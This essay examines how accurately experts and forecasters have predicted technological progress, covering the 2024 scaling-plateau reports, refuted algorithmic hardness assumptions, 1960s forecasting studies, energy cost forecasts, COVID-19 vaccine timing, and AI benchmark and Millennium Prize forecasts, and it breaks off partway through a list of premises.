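On 9 November 2024 the technology news site *The Information* reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3. Reuters and Bloomberg published similar stories within days. Reuters quoted Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left to start another company, as saying that results from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. (Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text.) Bloomberg reported that new models at Google and Anthropic had also disappointed their developers. Commentators soon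 summed this up as "AI has hit a wall", and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, said his earlier warnings had been confirmed.

Apart from Sutskever, most of the sources for these stories were unnamed employees and others close to the companies. Several of them were probably describing the same few models, so the three reports that week were not independent confirmations. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied publicly that "there is no wall". He had an obvious interest in saying so, and readers could not check either side's claims because the models were unreleased. None of the stories gave a date or a measure for judging later whether progress had stopped.

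The narrower claim, that larger pre-training runs were giving smaller gains for the money, had some merit. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and it trailed smaller models on hard reasoning problems. Those smaller models had learned through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI had previewed the first of them, o1, two months before the reports appeared. But even the narrower claim did not hold up well. When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, credited much of the improvement to better pre-training and said he saw no walls ahead.

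The broad claim that AI progress was stalling was wrong within weeks. In the same week as the first report, the research group Epoch AI published FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. By December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was solving about 40% of FrontierMath's main set. By October 2026, less than two years after the reports, a model had solved a research problem that specialists had been working on for decades.

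### Hardness assumptions

Simon and Newell expected a computer to produce an important theorem by 1968. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presents an algorithm from Anthropic's model Claude. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and Claude checked the main results with the proof assistant Lean.

The algorithm refutes two assumptions about how fast any program can solve certain problems. The first concerns 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. Checking every triple takes about *n*³ steps, and a method taught in introductory algorithms courses, which sorts the list first, takes about *n*². The 3SUM hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent below 2 by any fixed amount, however small. The second assumption was that the exponent for all-pairs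 shortest paths (APSP), the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, could not be lowered below 3 in the same way. The new algorithm solves 3SUM in about *n*^1.9992 steps and APSP in about *n*^2.9995.

These savings are tiny. For a list of a billion numbers, the new exponent saves a factor of (10⁹)^0.0008, or about 1.017, ignoring all other overhead. The number of steps would halve only when the list reached 2^1250 numbers, a figure with 377 digits. Even this small improvement refuted the hypotheses because they were stated precisely, though it would not have refuted an informal statement such as "3SUM takes about *n*² steps."

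The new method multiplies matrices (grids of numbers) but computes only some of the answers. Take a tall grid with *N* rows and *D* columns, multiply it by a wide one with *D* rows and *N* columns, and suppose that only *N*²/√*D* of the *N*² answers matter. Each answer takes about *D* steps, so computing the needed ones individually takes *D* × *N*²/√*D* = *N*²√*D* steps. Computing the whole grid the fast way takes slightly more than *N*² steps. When *D* is small enough compared with *N*, the new algorithm takes about *N*²/*D*^0.063 steps, fewer than the number of answers in the full grid. Alman and Vassilevska Williams explain that it adapts a method Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an identity Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Both the method and the identity had been available for more than forty years. They had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed.

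Researchers had described these beliefs carefully. Eight months before the 3SUM hypothesis was refuted, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, called it central to their field and a "long-standing barrier". In June 2025, Abboud, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Few Weights per Node*, described the general all-pairs shortest paths problem as "hypothesized to require cubic time". Vassilevska Williams worked on both papers. Neither paper gave a probability that its hypothesis was true or a date by which someone might refute it.

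A working assumption is a premise that people adopt to see what follows from it. Computer scientists had proved many statements of the form "if 3SUM needs about *n*² steps, then so does this problem in geometry". They did so with reductions, which turn a fast solution to one problem into a fast solution to another. All of those statements are still true. A researcher could use the assumption every day without predicting, for example, that there was a 95% chance that nobody would beat *n*² before 2040.

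Many of them did believe it, however. Alman and Vassilevska Williams recall that researchers had regarded one closely related problem, finding triangles in sparse networks, as among "the most reliably hard" in the field, and that the evidence seemed good. The belief also affected what people worked on, since a proof that a problem was as hard as 3SUM gave them a reason not to spend a year looking for a faster method. After the refutation, Fischer (2026) wrote in *Beyond 3SUM-Hardness for Geometric Problems* that the lower bounds for many geometric problems "have lost their foundation" and that the problems' true difficulty was open again.

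The evidence for the belief was decades of failed attempts by capable people on many connected problems. These failures were less independent than they looked, because reductions tie the problems together so tightly that one new idea could defeat them all at once, as happened here. By 17 November 2026, *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura et al., 2026) had given a different fast algorithm for 3SUM and disproved a more general hypothesis, about sums of *k* numbers, for every odd *k*. Other assumptions survive, including one about the time needed to solve logic puzzles, which the new method does not affect. Fischer treated the 3SUM hypothesis as a working assumption and responded to its loss by proposing a new one to build on.

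The belief about multiplication was closer to a prediction because it concerned what would happen next, although it named no date. In 1971 Schönhage and Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two *n*-digit numbers in slightly more than *n* log *n* steps and conjectured that *n* log *n* was the best possible. David Harvey and Joris van der Hoeven reached that speed in 2019. Harvey said at the time that they expected their work to be the last improvement, although nobody yet knew how to prove it. Seven years later, in October 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated algorithm that takes very slightly fewer steps, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in a blog post, *The Mathocalypse*.

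### What the cases share and where they differ

| Belief | Who is on record | Evidence that many agreed | Date given | Evidence for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplanes won't carry people | Kelvin, Newcomb | Enthusiasts' recollections | None | A law of scale |
| Atomic power is moonshine | Rutherford, Einstein | Very little | None | Measured energy losses |
| Machines will do any human work | Simon, Minsky | Weak, and a later poll points the other way | 1985 | Programs that proved known theorems |
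| Fusion power is coming | Bhabha, American officials | Government plans and a law | 1975, later about 2000 | The hydrogen bomb, early experiments |
| Driverless cars are imminent | Company executives | Press coverage, but specialists disagreed | 2017 to 2021 | Test drives |
| AI has hit a wall | Sutskever, unnamed staff | Three overlapping reports | None | Unreleased models |
| 3SUM and APSP are hard | Researchers, in print | Many papers, but no poll | None | Decades of failed attempts |

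Only the last belief has good evidence of broad acceptance among a defined group of experts, and its holders labelled it the most clearly as an assumption. The few specialists polled about driverless cars were more cautious than the public statements, while specialists in flight were more hopeful than the famous doubters. Someone who had asked the people working on either problem would have been less wrong than someone who relied on well-known names.

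The pessimists mostly reasoned well about the methods they knew. Rutherford's arithmetic was right for proton beams, and bigger pre-training runs did give OpenAI a disappointing model. But in both cases someone soon used a different method, and signs of it were already visible. James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's laboratory in 1932, and o1 was on sale when the scaling reports appeared. An argument that one method will fail gives little reason to think others will, unless it covers every possible method, as does the proof that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compasses.

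Optimists, by contrast, saw part of a system work and underestimated the rest. Proving theorems in logic, setting off a bomb and driving along a well-mapped road were real achievements, but each left out the parts that would take longest. Optimists also named dates more often than pessimists did, so their errors are easier to show.

The consequences of being wrong also differed. A physicist who ignored Szilard in 1933 lost little, since Szilard had no working design. By the autumn of 1939, ignoring him would have been reckless, although most people still thought a bomb unlikely. A reasonable dismissal can become dangerous if people keep quoting it after the evidence has changed.

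### Why lists of failures mislead

These cases were chosen because the beliefs in them turned out to be wrong, or are commonly said to have been, so they can't show how often experts are wrong. Suppose experts agreed on 1,000 claims about technology over a century. An author who wanted seven striking failures could easily find them whether 50 of the claims were false or 500, and might choose the same seven either way. To judge how often the experts were wrong, a reader would need to know how many correct claims the author had left out.

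The selection of cases starts with what people remember. In his *McClure's* article, Newcomb agreed with the scientists who had called it absurd to make rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. The experiment, which Congress had paid for, failed. He also thought that steerable balloons were possible but would never carry passengers and freight under ordinary conditions, and he was right apart from some celebrated services that ended in the 1930s. Hardly anyone quotes these passages. Chanute, who was right about aeroplanes, also predicted that machines rising straight up on screws would eventually replace those that take off along the ground, and few people criticise him for it.

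Experts' predictions also lose their hedges when they are quoted. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight*, about a record flight in 1911, already cited Newcomb as a mistaken authority, quoting his claim that no combination of "known substances, known forms of machines, and known forms of force" could carry people long distances through the air. That claim was wrong, but it concerned existing technology. According to the quotation archive Todayinsci, Newcomb had also written in October 1903, two months before the Wrights flew, that new natural forces would quite likely let people fly between continents faster than a bird in the twentieth century. Such flights did become possible that century, but without new forces.

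Lists of this kind overrepresent pessimists, because people who see a working technology are reminded of those who doubted it. Fewer people remember confident forecasts of things that never came, such as the 1950s forecasts of nuclear-powered cars. Correct doubts are remembered even less. In 1989 two chemists in Utah announced that they had produced fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most physicists rejected the claim within months, and no one has since built a working power source from it. If the chemists had been right, those physicists would now be listed with Kelvin and Rutherford.

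To estimate how often experts are wrong, researchers have to collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes, and then score all of them.

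## How surveyed and structured forecasts have scored

A few studies come close to that standard. Their organisers recorded a known group's predictions, and somebody later compared these with events. The studies cover technology in general as seen in the 1960s, energy costs, one vaccine and a good deal of AI, so the record is much fuller for some fields than for others.

### Two long-range forecasts from the 1960s

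*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) describes a RAND Delphi study of the next fifty years. Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people. Of the 82 who replied, about half worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels each answered four rounds of questions on one subject, such as space, automation or scientific breakthroughs. The published date for each development is the median of the years by which panellists gave it an even chance of happening.

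| Development | Median date | Middle half of the panel's dates | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global satellite communications | 1968 | 1967–1970 | Intelsat reached global coverage in 1969 |
| Reliable weather forecasts | 1975 | 1972–1988 | Unclear, because nobody defined "reliable" |
| Fusion power | 1986 | 1980–2000 | Not yet |
| Some control over regional weather | 1990 | 1987–2000 | Not yet |
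| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | 1983–2000 | Not yet |
| Correcting some hereditary defects by changing genes | 2000 | 1990–2010 | French doctors did this for infants with an immune disorder in 2000 |

The ranges show only how far the panellists disagreed. About three-quarters of them gave fusion power an even chance by 2000 or earlier.

The space panel agreed more closely than any other about the next 15 years, which Gordon and Helmer attributed to the firm timetable that space agencies were then following. Their summary of the world of 1984 includes a permanent base on the Moon and crewed flights past Mars and Venus. The experts had all based their forecasts on the same plan, so the forecasts failed together when governments stopped funding it.

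The population panel did worse than simple extrapolation, at least up to 2000. It expected the world's population to grow from 3.1 billion to 5.1 billion by 2000 and about 8 billion by 2100. The population actually reached 6.1 billion in 2000 and passed 8 billion in 2022. Growth of 2% a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given 3.1 × 1.02³⁷, or a little under 6.5 billion, in 2000. The panellists were right that growth would slow, but expected it to happen decades too early.

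Some forecasts also changed greatly between rounds. The panel's median date for the widespread use of drugs to change people's personalities went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer suspected that clearer wording had brought the answers closer together, but they were unsure why the median had moved. An official who read only the final round would have seen a fairly narrow range, 1980 to 2000, and would not have known that the median had recently been 2050.

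RAND's own review, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman 2020), is more favorable, counting artificial organs, oral contraception and automatic translation among the successes. But the forecast summary for 1984 had translating machines already in use, and they became good enough for everyday reading only in the 2010s. Contributors to another Delphi study, from 1969, reviewed their own forecasts eight years later. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports that the forecasts looked over-optimistic by then and that many of the contributors were thoroughly disillusioned with the project.

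The other much-studied forecast of the period is a list of 100 innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century". Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published it in their 1967 book *The Year 2000*. They wrote that for each item one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely before 2000. The list is therefore closer to an informal consensus judgement than to a survey, but it is useful because somebody later scored every item.

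For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight technologists rate each forecast on a five-point scale and averaged their ratings. About 45% of the forecasts passed. Forecasts of pervasive business use of computers and of television broadcasts direct from satellites to homes scored well. Forecasts of human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives were among the worst.

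Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. In Muehlhauser's *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (2016), a review for a philanthropic funder, this means that they expected at least 90 of the 100 to happen. On that reading, and giving every item a probability of 90%, their average Brier score is

0.45 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.55 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.45

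Forecasting 50% for every item would have scored 0.25. Muehlhauser allows for a milder reading, in which Kahn and Wiener gave each item a probability of perhaps 65 to 90%, but thinks it less likely. They also printed a separate list of 25 "less likely" items, which they described as roughly even bets. This suggests they were much surer of the main list. It is harder to tell whether other experts in 1967 would have done better, because nobody asked them about the same items.

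About 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than about 50%. Albright attributes this to steady improvements in the performance and cost of computing, which were already visible in 1967 and which forecasters could extend. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, argues that extending trends misled forecasters in other fields. Anyone who projected the pace of the 1960s would have expected far more progress in materials, transport and medicine than happened. Electronics was the one large area where they would have expected too little.

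### Energy costs

Forecasts of energy costs are easier to score than forecasts of breakthroughs, because the outcome is a price. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared experts' forecasts with those of simple models for six technologies that had both elicited forecasts and real cost data. They checked forecasts made as if from various past years against actual costs in 2019. Some models used the experience curve, and others assumed that cost falls by a constant percentage each year.

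The models' ranges contained the actual 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were closer to it. But almost every technology became cheaper than any of the methods had predicted. Meng and colleagues think this is because government policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector in ways that neither past data nor the experts had captured.

The models' advantage depends on choosing a sensible model. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 analysis of the machines that split water to make hydrogen, shows that two analysts can assume the same experience rate and still forecast very different costs, because one counts capacity worldwide and the other counts each region or design separately. Both choices are defensible, and an analyst who tries several models after the fact will easily find one that beats the experts.

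Wind experts underestimated how far costs would fall. In 2015, researchers surveyed 163 wind specialists around the world. Each gave a typical future cost, a low cost with a 10% chance that the real one would be lower, and a high cost with a 10% chance that it would be higher. Between 2014 and 2019, the cost of electricity fell by 28 to 36% for onshore wind and 28 to 49% for offshore wind, depending on the estimate. These falls were far larger than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), from the laboratory that led the survey, says the experts got it wrong, along with virtually everyone else who made a forecast at the time.

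The experts had underrated several developments. Governments began to award contracts by auction, which forced developers to cut prices. Turbines grew faster than expected, and by 2019 their capacity had already grown by almost half as much as the experts had forecast for 2030. Interest rates and steel prices also fell. The organisers had told the experts to ignore such economy-wide changes, so missing them was not the experts' fault, but correcting for them closes only a small part of the gap.

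A simple model would not have forecast these costs accurately either. Onshore costs had historically fallen by 10 to 20% with each doubling of capacity, and in those five years they fell by 35 to 46%. Offshore costs had been rising for some years before the survey, so extending the trend would have predicted further increases. The experts at least foresaw that costs would start to fall.

The experts who did best had given lower typical costs and wider gaps between their typical and low-cost cases. Their optimism might have been luck, since any optimist would have done well in those years, but the wider gaps would have helped in other years too. When the organisers repeated the survey in 2020 with 140 experts, the predicted costs for 2050 were about half those predicted in 2015, mostly because the experts expected roughly the same percentage fall from a lower starting price. According to *Clean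 technology cost projections*, many projections for solar panels and batteries were still too pessimistic in 2025.

Experts have also expected too much of green technology. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 asked 169 experts and superforecasters for predictions on 172 questions, of which 38 had known answers by mid-2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the organisers compare forecasts for 2024 with what happened:

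| | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

The experts' forecasts for carbon capture were too high by a factor of 60. Companies had announced large plants but built few of them, whereas wind developers had thousands of orders to fill. Both groups of experts misjudged how many machines other people would pay for, though they understood the machines well enough.

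### A vaccine

In late June 2020, researchers at McGill University in Montreal asked 28 vaccine specialists, who had worked in the field for an average of 25 years, when a COVID-19 vaccine would be available to the general public in the United States. On average, their best guess was September or October 2021, their soonest possible date was June 2021, and their latest was July 2022. They also gave about a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked.

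On 9 November 2020 Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective in a large trial, and American regulators authorised it on 11 December. By 19 April 2021 every adult in the United States was eligible for a vaccine. If eligibility counts as availability, vaccines became available about two months before the average of the soonest dates the specialists gave.

The forecasters had good evidence. The fastest vaccine until then, for mumps, had taken about four years, and most candidates fail, so a forecast of 15 months was already far shorter than the record suggested. But governments had agreed to pay for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and companies ran stages of testing side by side that normally run one after another. The virus was also spreading so fast that trials quickly had enough cases to produce a result.

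An informal forecast did better. In early March 2020 Anthony Fauci, who led the US government's infectious disease institute, said a vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. The date when every adult became eligible falls within that range. Fauci had an advantage over most of the specialists because his institute was helping to develop one of the vaccines. This is also only one case, and many other informal forecasts that spring were much too pessimistic.

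### What AI researchers expected in 2016

The earliest of the three surveys by Grace's team asked AI researchers about 32 specific milestones as well as human-level AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the answers that 352 researchers, 21% of those contacted, gave in May and June 2016. At least 24 people considered each milestone. Each date below is mid-2016 plus the median number of years they gave.

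| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | About on time. A program beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | Late. Robots in 2024 demonstrations were still much slower |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | 2024 | About three years early, with OpenAI's Codex in 2021 |
| Write a good history essay for a high-school class | 2026 | About three years early, with ChatGPT in late 2022 |
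| Beat the best Go players after training on no more games than they have played | 2034 | No clear test |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | About 25 years early, in 2025 |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems, and choose which ones to prove | 2059 | Partly achieved by 2026 |

The Putnam result came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student had scored 90. For the last milestone, AI systems proved results in autumn 2026 that were good enough for any leading journal, but people had posed the problems. The milestone arrived more than 30 years early if the proofs alone count, and has not arrived if AI must also pose the problems.

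The 2016 survey asked experts when a machine could beat the best Go players after playing only about as many games as a human champion. The question was written with AlphaGo in mind, since DeepMind's program had beaten Lee Sedol in March 2016, two months before the survey opened. The survey estimated that Lee had played roughly 50,000 games and AlphaGo perhaps a hundred million. People often leave out the limit on games and report that experts thought a computer was more than a decade away from beating the best players, when one had just done so. DeepMind's later AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games against itself before it beat the version that had defeated Lee, which is far fewer than AlphaGo but still about a hundred times as many as Lee. The experts' forecast has not been proved wrong so far, though it may well be.

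Forecasting shortly before an event did not help much either. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), AI researchers who answered the next survey in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, still thought AI was years away from writing the history essay.

### Test scores and a gold medal

From 2021, forecasters had better-defined targets because AI researchers publish scores on standard tests called benchmarks. That August, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of problems from school competitions. They expected about 13% by June 2022, but the best model scored 50%. Sarma and colleagues report that over two years of such questions, the results fell at the edge of what forecasters had thought possible. The crowd on Metaculus and Steinhardt's own predictions were the best calibrated,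 and the hired superforecasters missed by the most. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reports that the AI experts did worse than the hired forecasters, so the two accounts disagree about which group did worst.

Participants in the 2022 tournament made the same error on a larger scale. They gave probabilities for the scores that models later reached on three benchmarks, and for a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

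| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

If each row counts as a yes-or-no question, the experts' average Brier score is about 0.58 and the superforecasters' is about 0.82. The experts were less wrong, but they still scored much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

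The four misses on AI are weaker evidence than they look, however, because they share a cause. Language models improved much faster than people expected, and anyone who underestimated this was bound to miss on all four questions. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.7, the four questions count as about 4 / (1 + 3 × 0.7), or 1.3, independent questions.

Over all 38 questions, which also covered weapons, disease and climate, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Both did much better than educated members of the public, but neither did better than simply assuming that nothing would change or that the current trend would continue. Many of the questions were about rare disasters that did not happen or quantities that move slowly, and those assumptions are hard to beat on such questions. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts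 improved accuracy a lot. The median was probably slightly better than assuming no change, but no better than extending the trend.

The organisers also hoped to learn whose opinions about the distant future deserve more trust. They compared people's accuracy on the short-term questions with their estimates of catastrophic risks by 2100 and found no correlation. People who believed AI was very dangerous and people who believed it was safe were about equally accurate.

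### A forecast that was nearly right

Not everyone underestimated AI. Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 the website AI Digest asked its readers to forecast the best scores on five benchmarks at the end of 2025, and 421 people took part. Epoch AI, which helped to analyse the results, scored the median answers:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Actual |
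|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research tasks (1 = a skilled engineer) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software faults | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecast was almost exact on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. These forecasts were far more accurate than those of the 2022 tournament, perhaps partly because they looked only a year ahead and everyone had by then seen several years of rapid gains. The respondents were also unusual, since half of them expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. But those who expected this later predicted the benchmarks just as well, so that belief does not explain the accuracy.

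The forecast also benefited from lucky timing. On 20 December 2024, during the survey, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on FrontierMath. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. The published 40% therefore combines those earlier forecasts, at least half of which were surpassed within three weeks, with forecasts from people who had seen the news.

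The same readers did worse on questions about the world outside the laboratory. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annual revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the organisers, who had supplied an out-of-date starting figure of $4.7 billion when the true one was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, revenue grew nearly fivefold in a year, while most respondents who explained their forecasts had assumed that it would double or triple. The readers also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

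Four other questions depended on OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity and 65% for autonomy, and both happened. The median for chemical and biological weapons was only 30%, but Epoch AI counted that increase as having happened too. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to leave the weapons question unscored because OpenAI had rewritten its rating system halfway through the year. OpenAI also dropped its persuasion category, so nobody could score the fourth question.

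The LEAP panel's record has been closer to the tournament's than to that of the AI Digest readers. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved five where the 2026 forecast implied about two, and a single test that small can mislead.

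In April and May 2026 the panel forecast a measure from the research group METR, which is the length of software task, in hours of an expert's time, that a model completes 80% of the time. The best figure was then 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and superforecasters expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the growth the panel had expected over eight months appeared in less than three weeks.

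### Solving a problem and having it recognised

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, LEAP asked its panel for the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" another. The median expert answered 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. For 2030, superforecasters gave 20.5%, against 20.4% for experts. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 10% to 50%.

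The median for 2030 happens to match the probability implied by people's record on the problems. They have solved one in the 25 years since the prizes began, or 0.04 a year, which gives a 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%, chance of at least one more in five years. Panellists who gave low probabilities often relied on this record, and one quoted the Clay institute's president, who had said in June that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Panellists who gave high probabilities often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who had said in January 2025 that the company was close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half. Later press reports suggested that this was the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for how fluids move.

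In September 2026, 20 months after Hassabis spoke, AI solved Navier–Stokes. On 20 November it proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. A week before that, one forecasting site still showed 2035 as the expected date of a proof.

The proof did not meet the question's resolution criteria, so the LEAP experts' 20% forecast should not be scored as if the event had happened four years early, which would give a Brier score of (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland, who took part in the panel and works on it, explains that "solved" meant that the Clay institute had recognised the solution. For "substantially assist", five mathematicians in the field would have to agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution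 probably could not have existed without the AI.

Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), recognition takes a long time:

1. A refereed journal of worldwide repute, or another outlet that the institute approves, publishes the solution.
2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine it.
3. The institute judges that mathematicians generally accept the solution.
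4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, a committee of at least three people examines it and reports.
5. The institute decides whether to award a prize.

The last three steps have no deadline, and the institute keeps its deliberations private. For the one problem solved before 2026, the Poincaré conjecture, more than seven years passed between the publication of the solution and the award.

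If a journal publishes the Navier–Stokes proof in December 2027, the institute cannot recognise it before December 2029, which leaves one year for the remaining steps before the end of 2030. If the journal takes until 2029, the LEAP question for 2030 cannot resolve as "yes" because of that proof. The experts' doubts could then be officially scored as correct, even though AI had solved two of the problems by the end of 2026.

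The probability of recognition by 2030 is roughly the chance of a proof in time multiplied by the chance that the formalities finish in time:

| | Chance of a proof early enough | Chance that recognition follows by 2030 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who expects fast AI and slow officials | 80% | 25% | 20% |
| Forecaster who expects slow AI and never read the rules | 20% | 100% | 20% |

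After September 2026, the first of these two people looks like a much better judge of AI than the second, but a reader can't distinguish them from a table of answers.

The answers for 2027 suggest that many panellists resembled the second. For a solution to be recognised by the end of 2027, a qualifying journal would have had to publish it by the end of 2025, only a few months after the survey. Mayland, who had read the rules, gave this a 2% chance and would have gone lower if part of the question had not been loosely worded. Half of the experts gave it 10% or more. Nothing in their explanations suggests that they thought a solution was about to appear in print, so they were probably forecasting when the problem would be solved rather than when the solution would be recognised. Mayland gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

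A Metaculus question from 2024 asked when an AI working alone would settle one of the problems, and required publication in a peer-reviewed journal but no two-year wait. The median answer was August 2035 in the summer of 2025 and had moved to December 2035 by June 2026, three months before AI solved Navier–Stokes. Journals can take years to review a difficult proof, but they are unlikely to take nine. Only 17 people contributed to the forecast, and they gave about a 26% chance to a date before 2030. On another Metaculus question, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI* by isinlor (2020), forecasters gave a 38% chance in November 2025 that AI would solve the next of the problems to be settled. That forecast came closer than the others because the question did not ask for a date.

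Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a probability, had also been slow. The odds on P versus NP, another of the prize problems, jumped overnight. The size of a jump limits how likely traders can have thought the news was, because the price before the news must be at least the chance of the news multiplied by the price after it. If the price rises from 10% to 30%, traders can have thought the news at most one-third likely, since one-third of 30% is already 10%.

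### Which way the errors run

Forecasters expected too much of Moon bases, fusion, hydrogen and carbon capture, and too little of wind turbines, the COVID-19 vaccine and AI that works with text, code and mathematics. Funding could explain most of these errors, though this is only a guess from about a dozen cases. The technologies that fell short of forecasts lost their funding or never got it, while those that beat forecasts received a lot. Engineers know a great deal about their machines, but not much more than anyone else about what governments and investors will pay for.

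The recent record also makes forecasters look more pessimistic than they are, because the first errors to show up are developments that arrive early. In 2016 researchers expected a machine to match the best Putnam students by 2050, and by 2025 it was clear that their date was too late. If the machine were instead going to arrive in 2080, nobody could show the error until after 2050. Any list of long-range forecasts scored after ten years will therefore contain many dates that were too late and few that were too early. The 1960s forecasts avoid this problem because their dates have passed, and most of them were too optimistic.

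A safer conclusion is that experts' ranges were too narrow. Actual outcomes fell outside both the wind specialists' 10% case and the vaccine specialists' soonest date, and Meng and colleagues found that experts' ranges for 2030 were still generally narrower than those from models. Similarly, in tests of structured expert judgement, only about a quarter of experts were well calibrated. A sensible correction for planners is to widen the range in both directions. Shifting every forecast earlier because AI and wind advanced faster than expected would have made the forecasts for fusion and carbon capture worse.

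Overall, it has mattered little whether forecasts came from superforecasters or experts. The two groups were about equally accurate in the 2022 tournament and gave the same answer on the Millennium problems. Experts forecast AI benchmarks more accurately, but superforecasters now expect faster progress than experts do on some questions, such as when AI will manage eight-hour software tasks (2028, against 2030 for experts).

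It is unclear how well these results apply to other technologies. Most of the scored forecasts were about quantities already measured every year, such as prices or test scores, and most came due within five years. Energy and AI also attracted enormous investment in the years studied. Hardly anyone has scored forecasts about technologies that did not yet work at all, except in the 1960s lists, where about half or more of such forecasts failed. A forecast that fusion will supply a grid by 2045 is much more like the forecasts in those lists than like a forecast of next year's benchmark score.

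## Does agreement among experts justify a forecast?

Suppose someone hears that experts agree there will be no commercial fusion plant before 2045, and has to decide how far to change their own forecast. The argument for changing it only a little has five premises:

1. The opinions that any one person hears are a biased sample of the field.
2. The people who hold those opinions have influenced one another or used the same sources.
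3. The claim they agree on usually lacks a date and a probability.
4. Knowing a field is a different skill from forecasting it.
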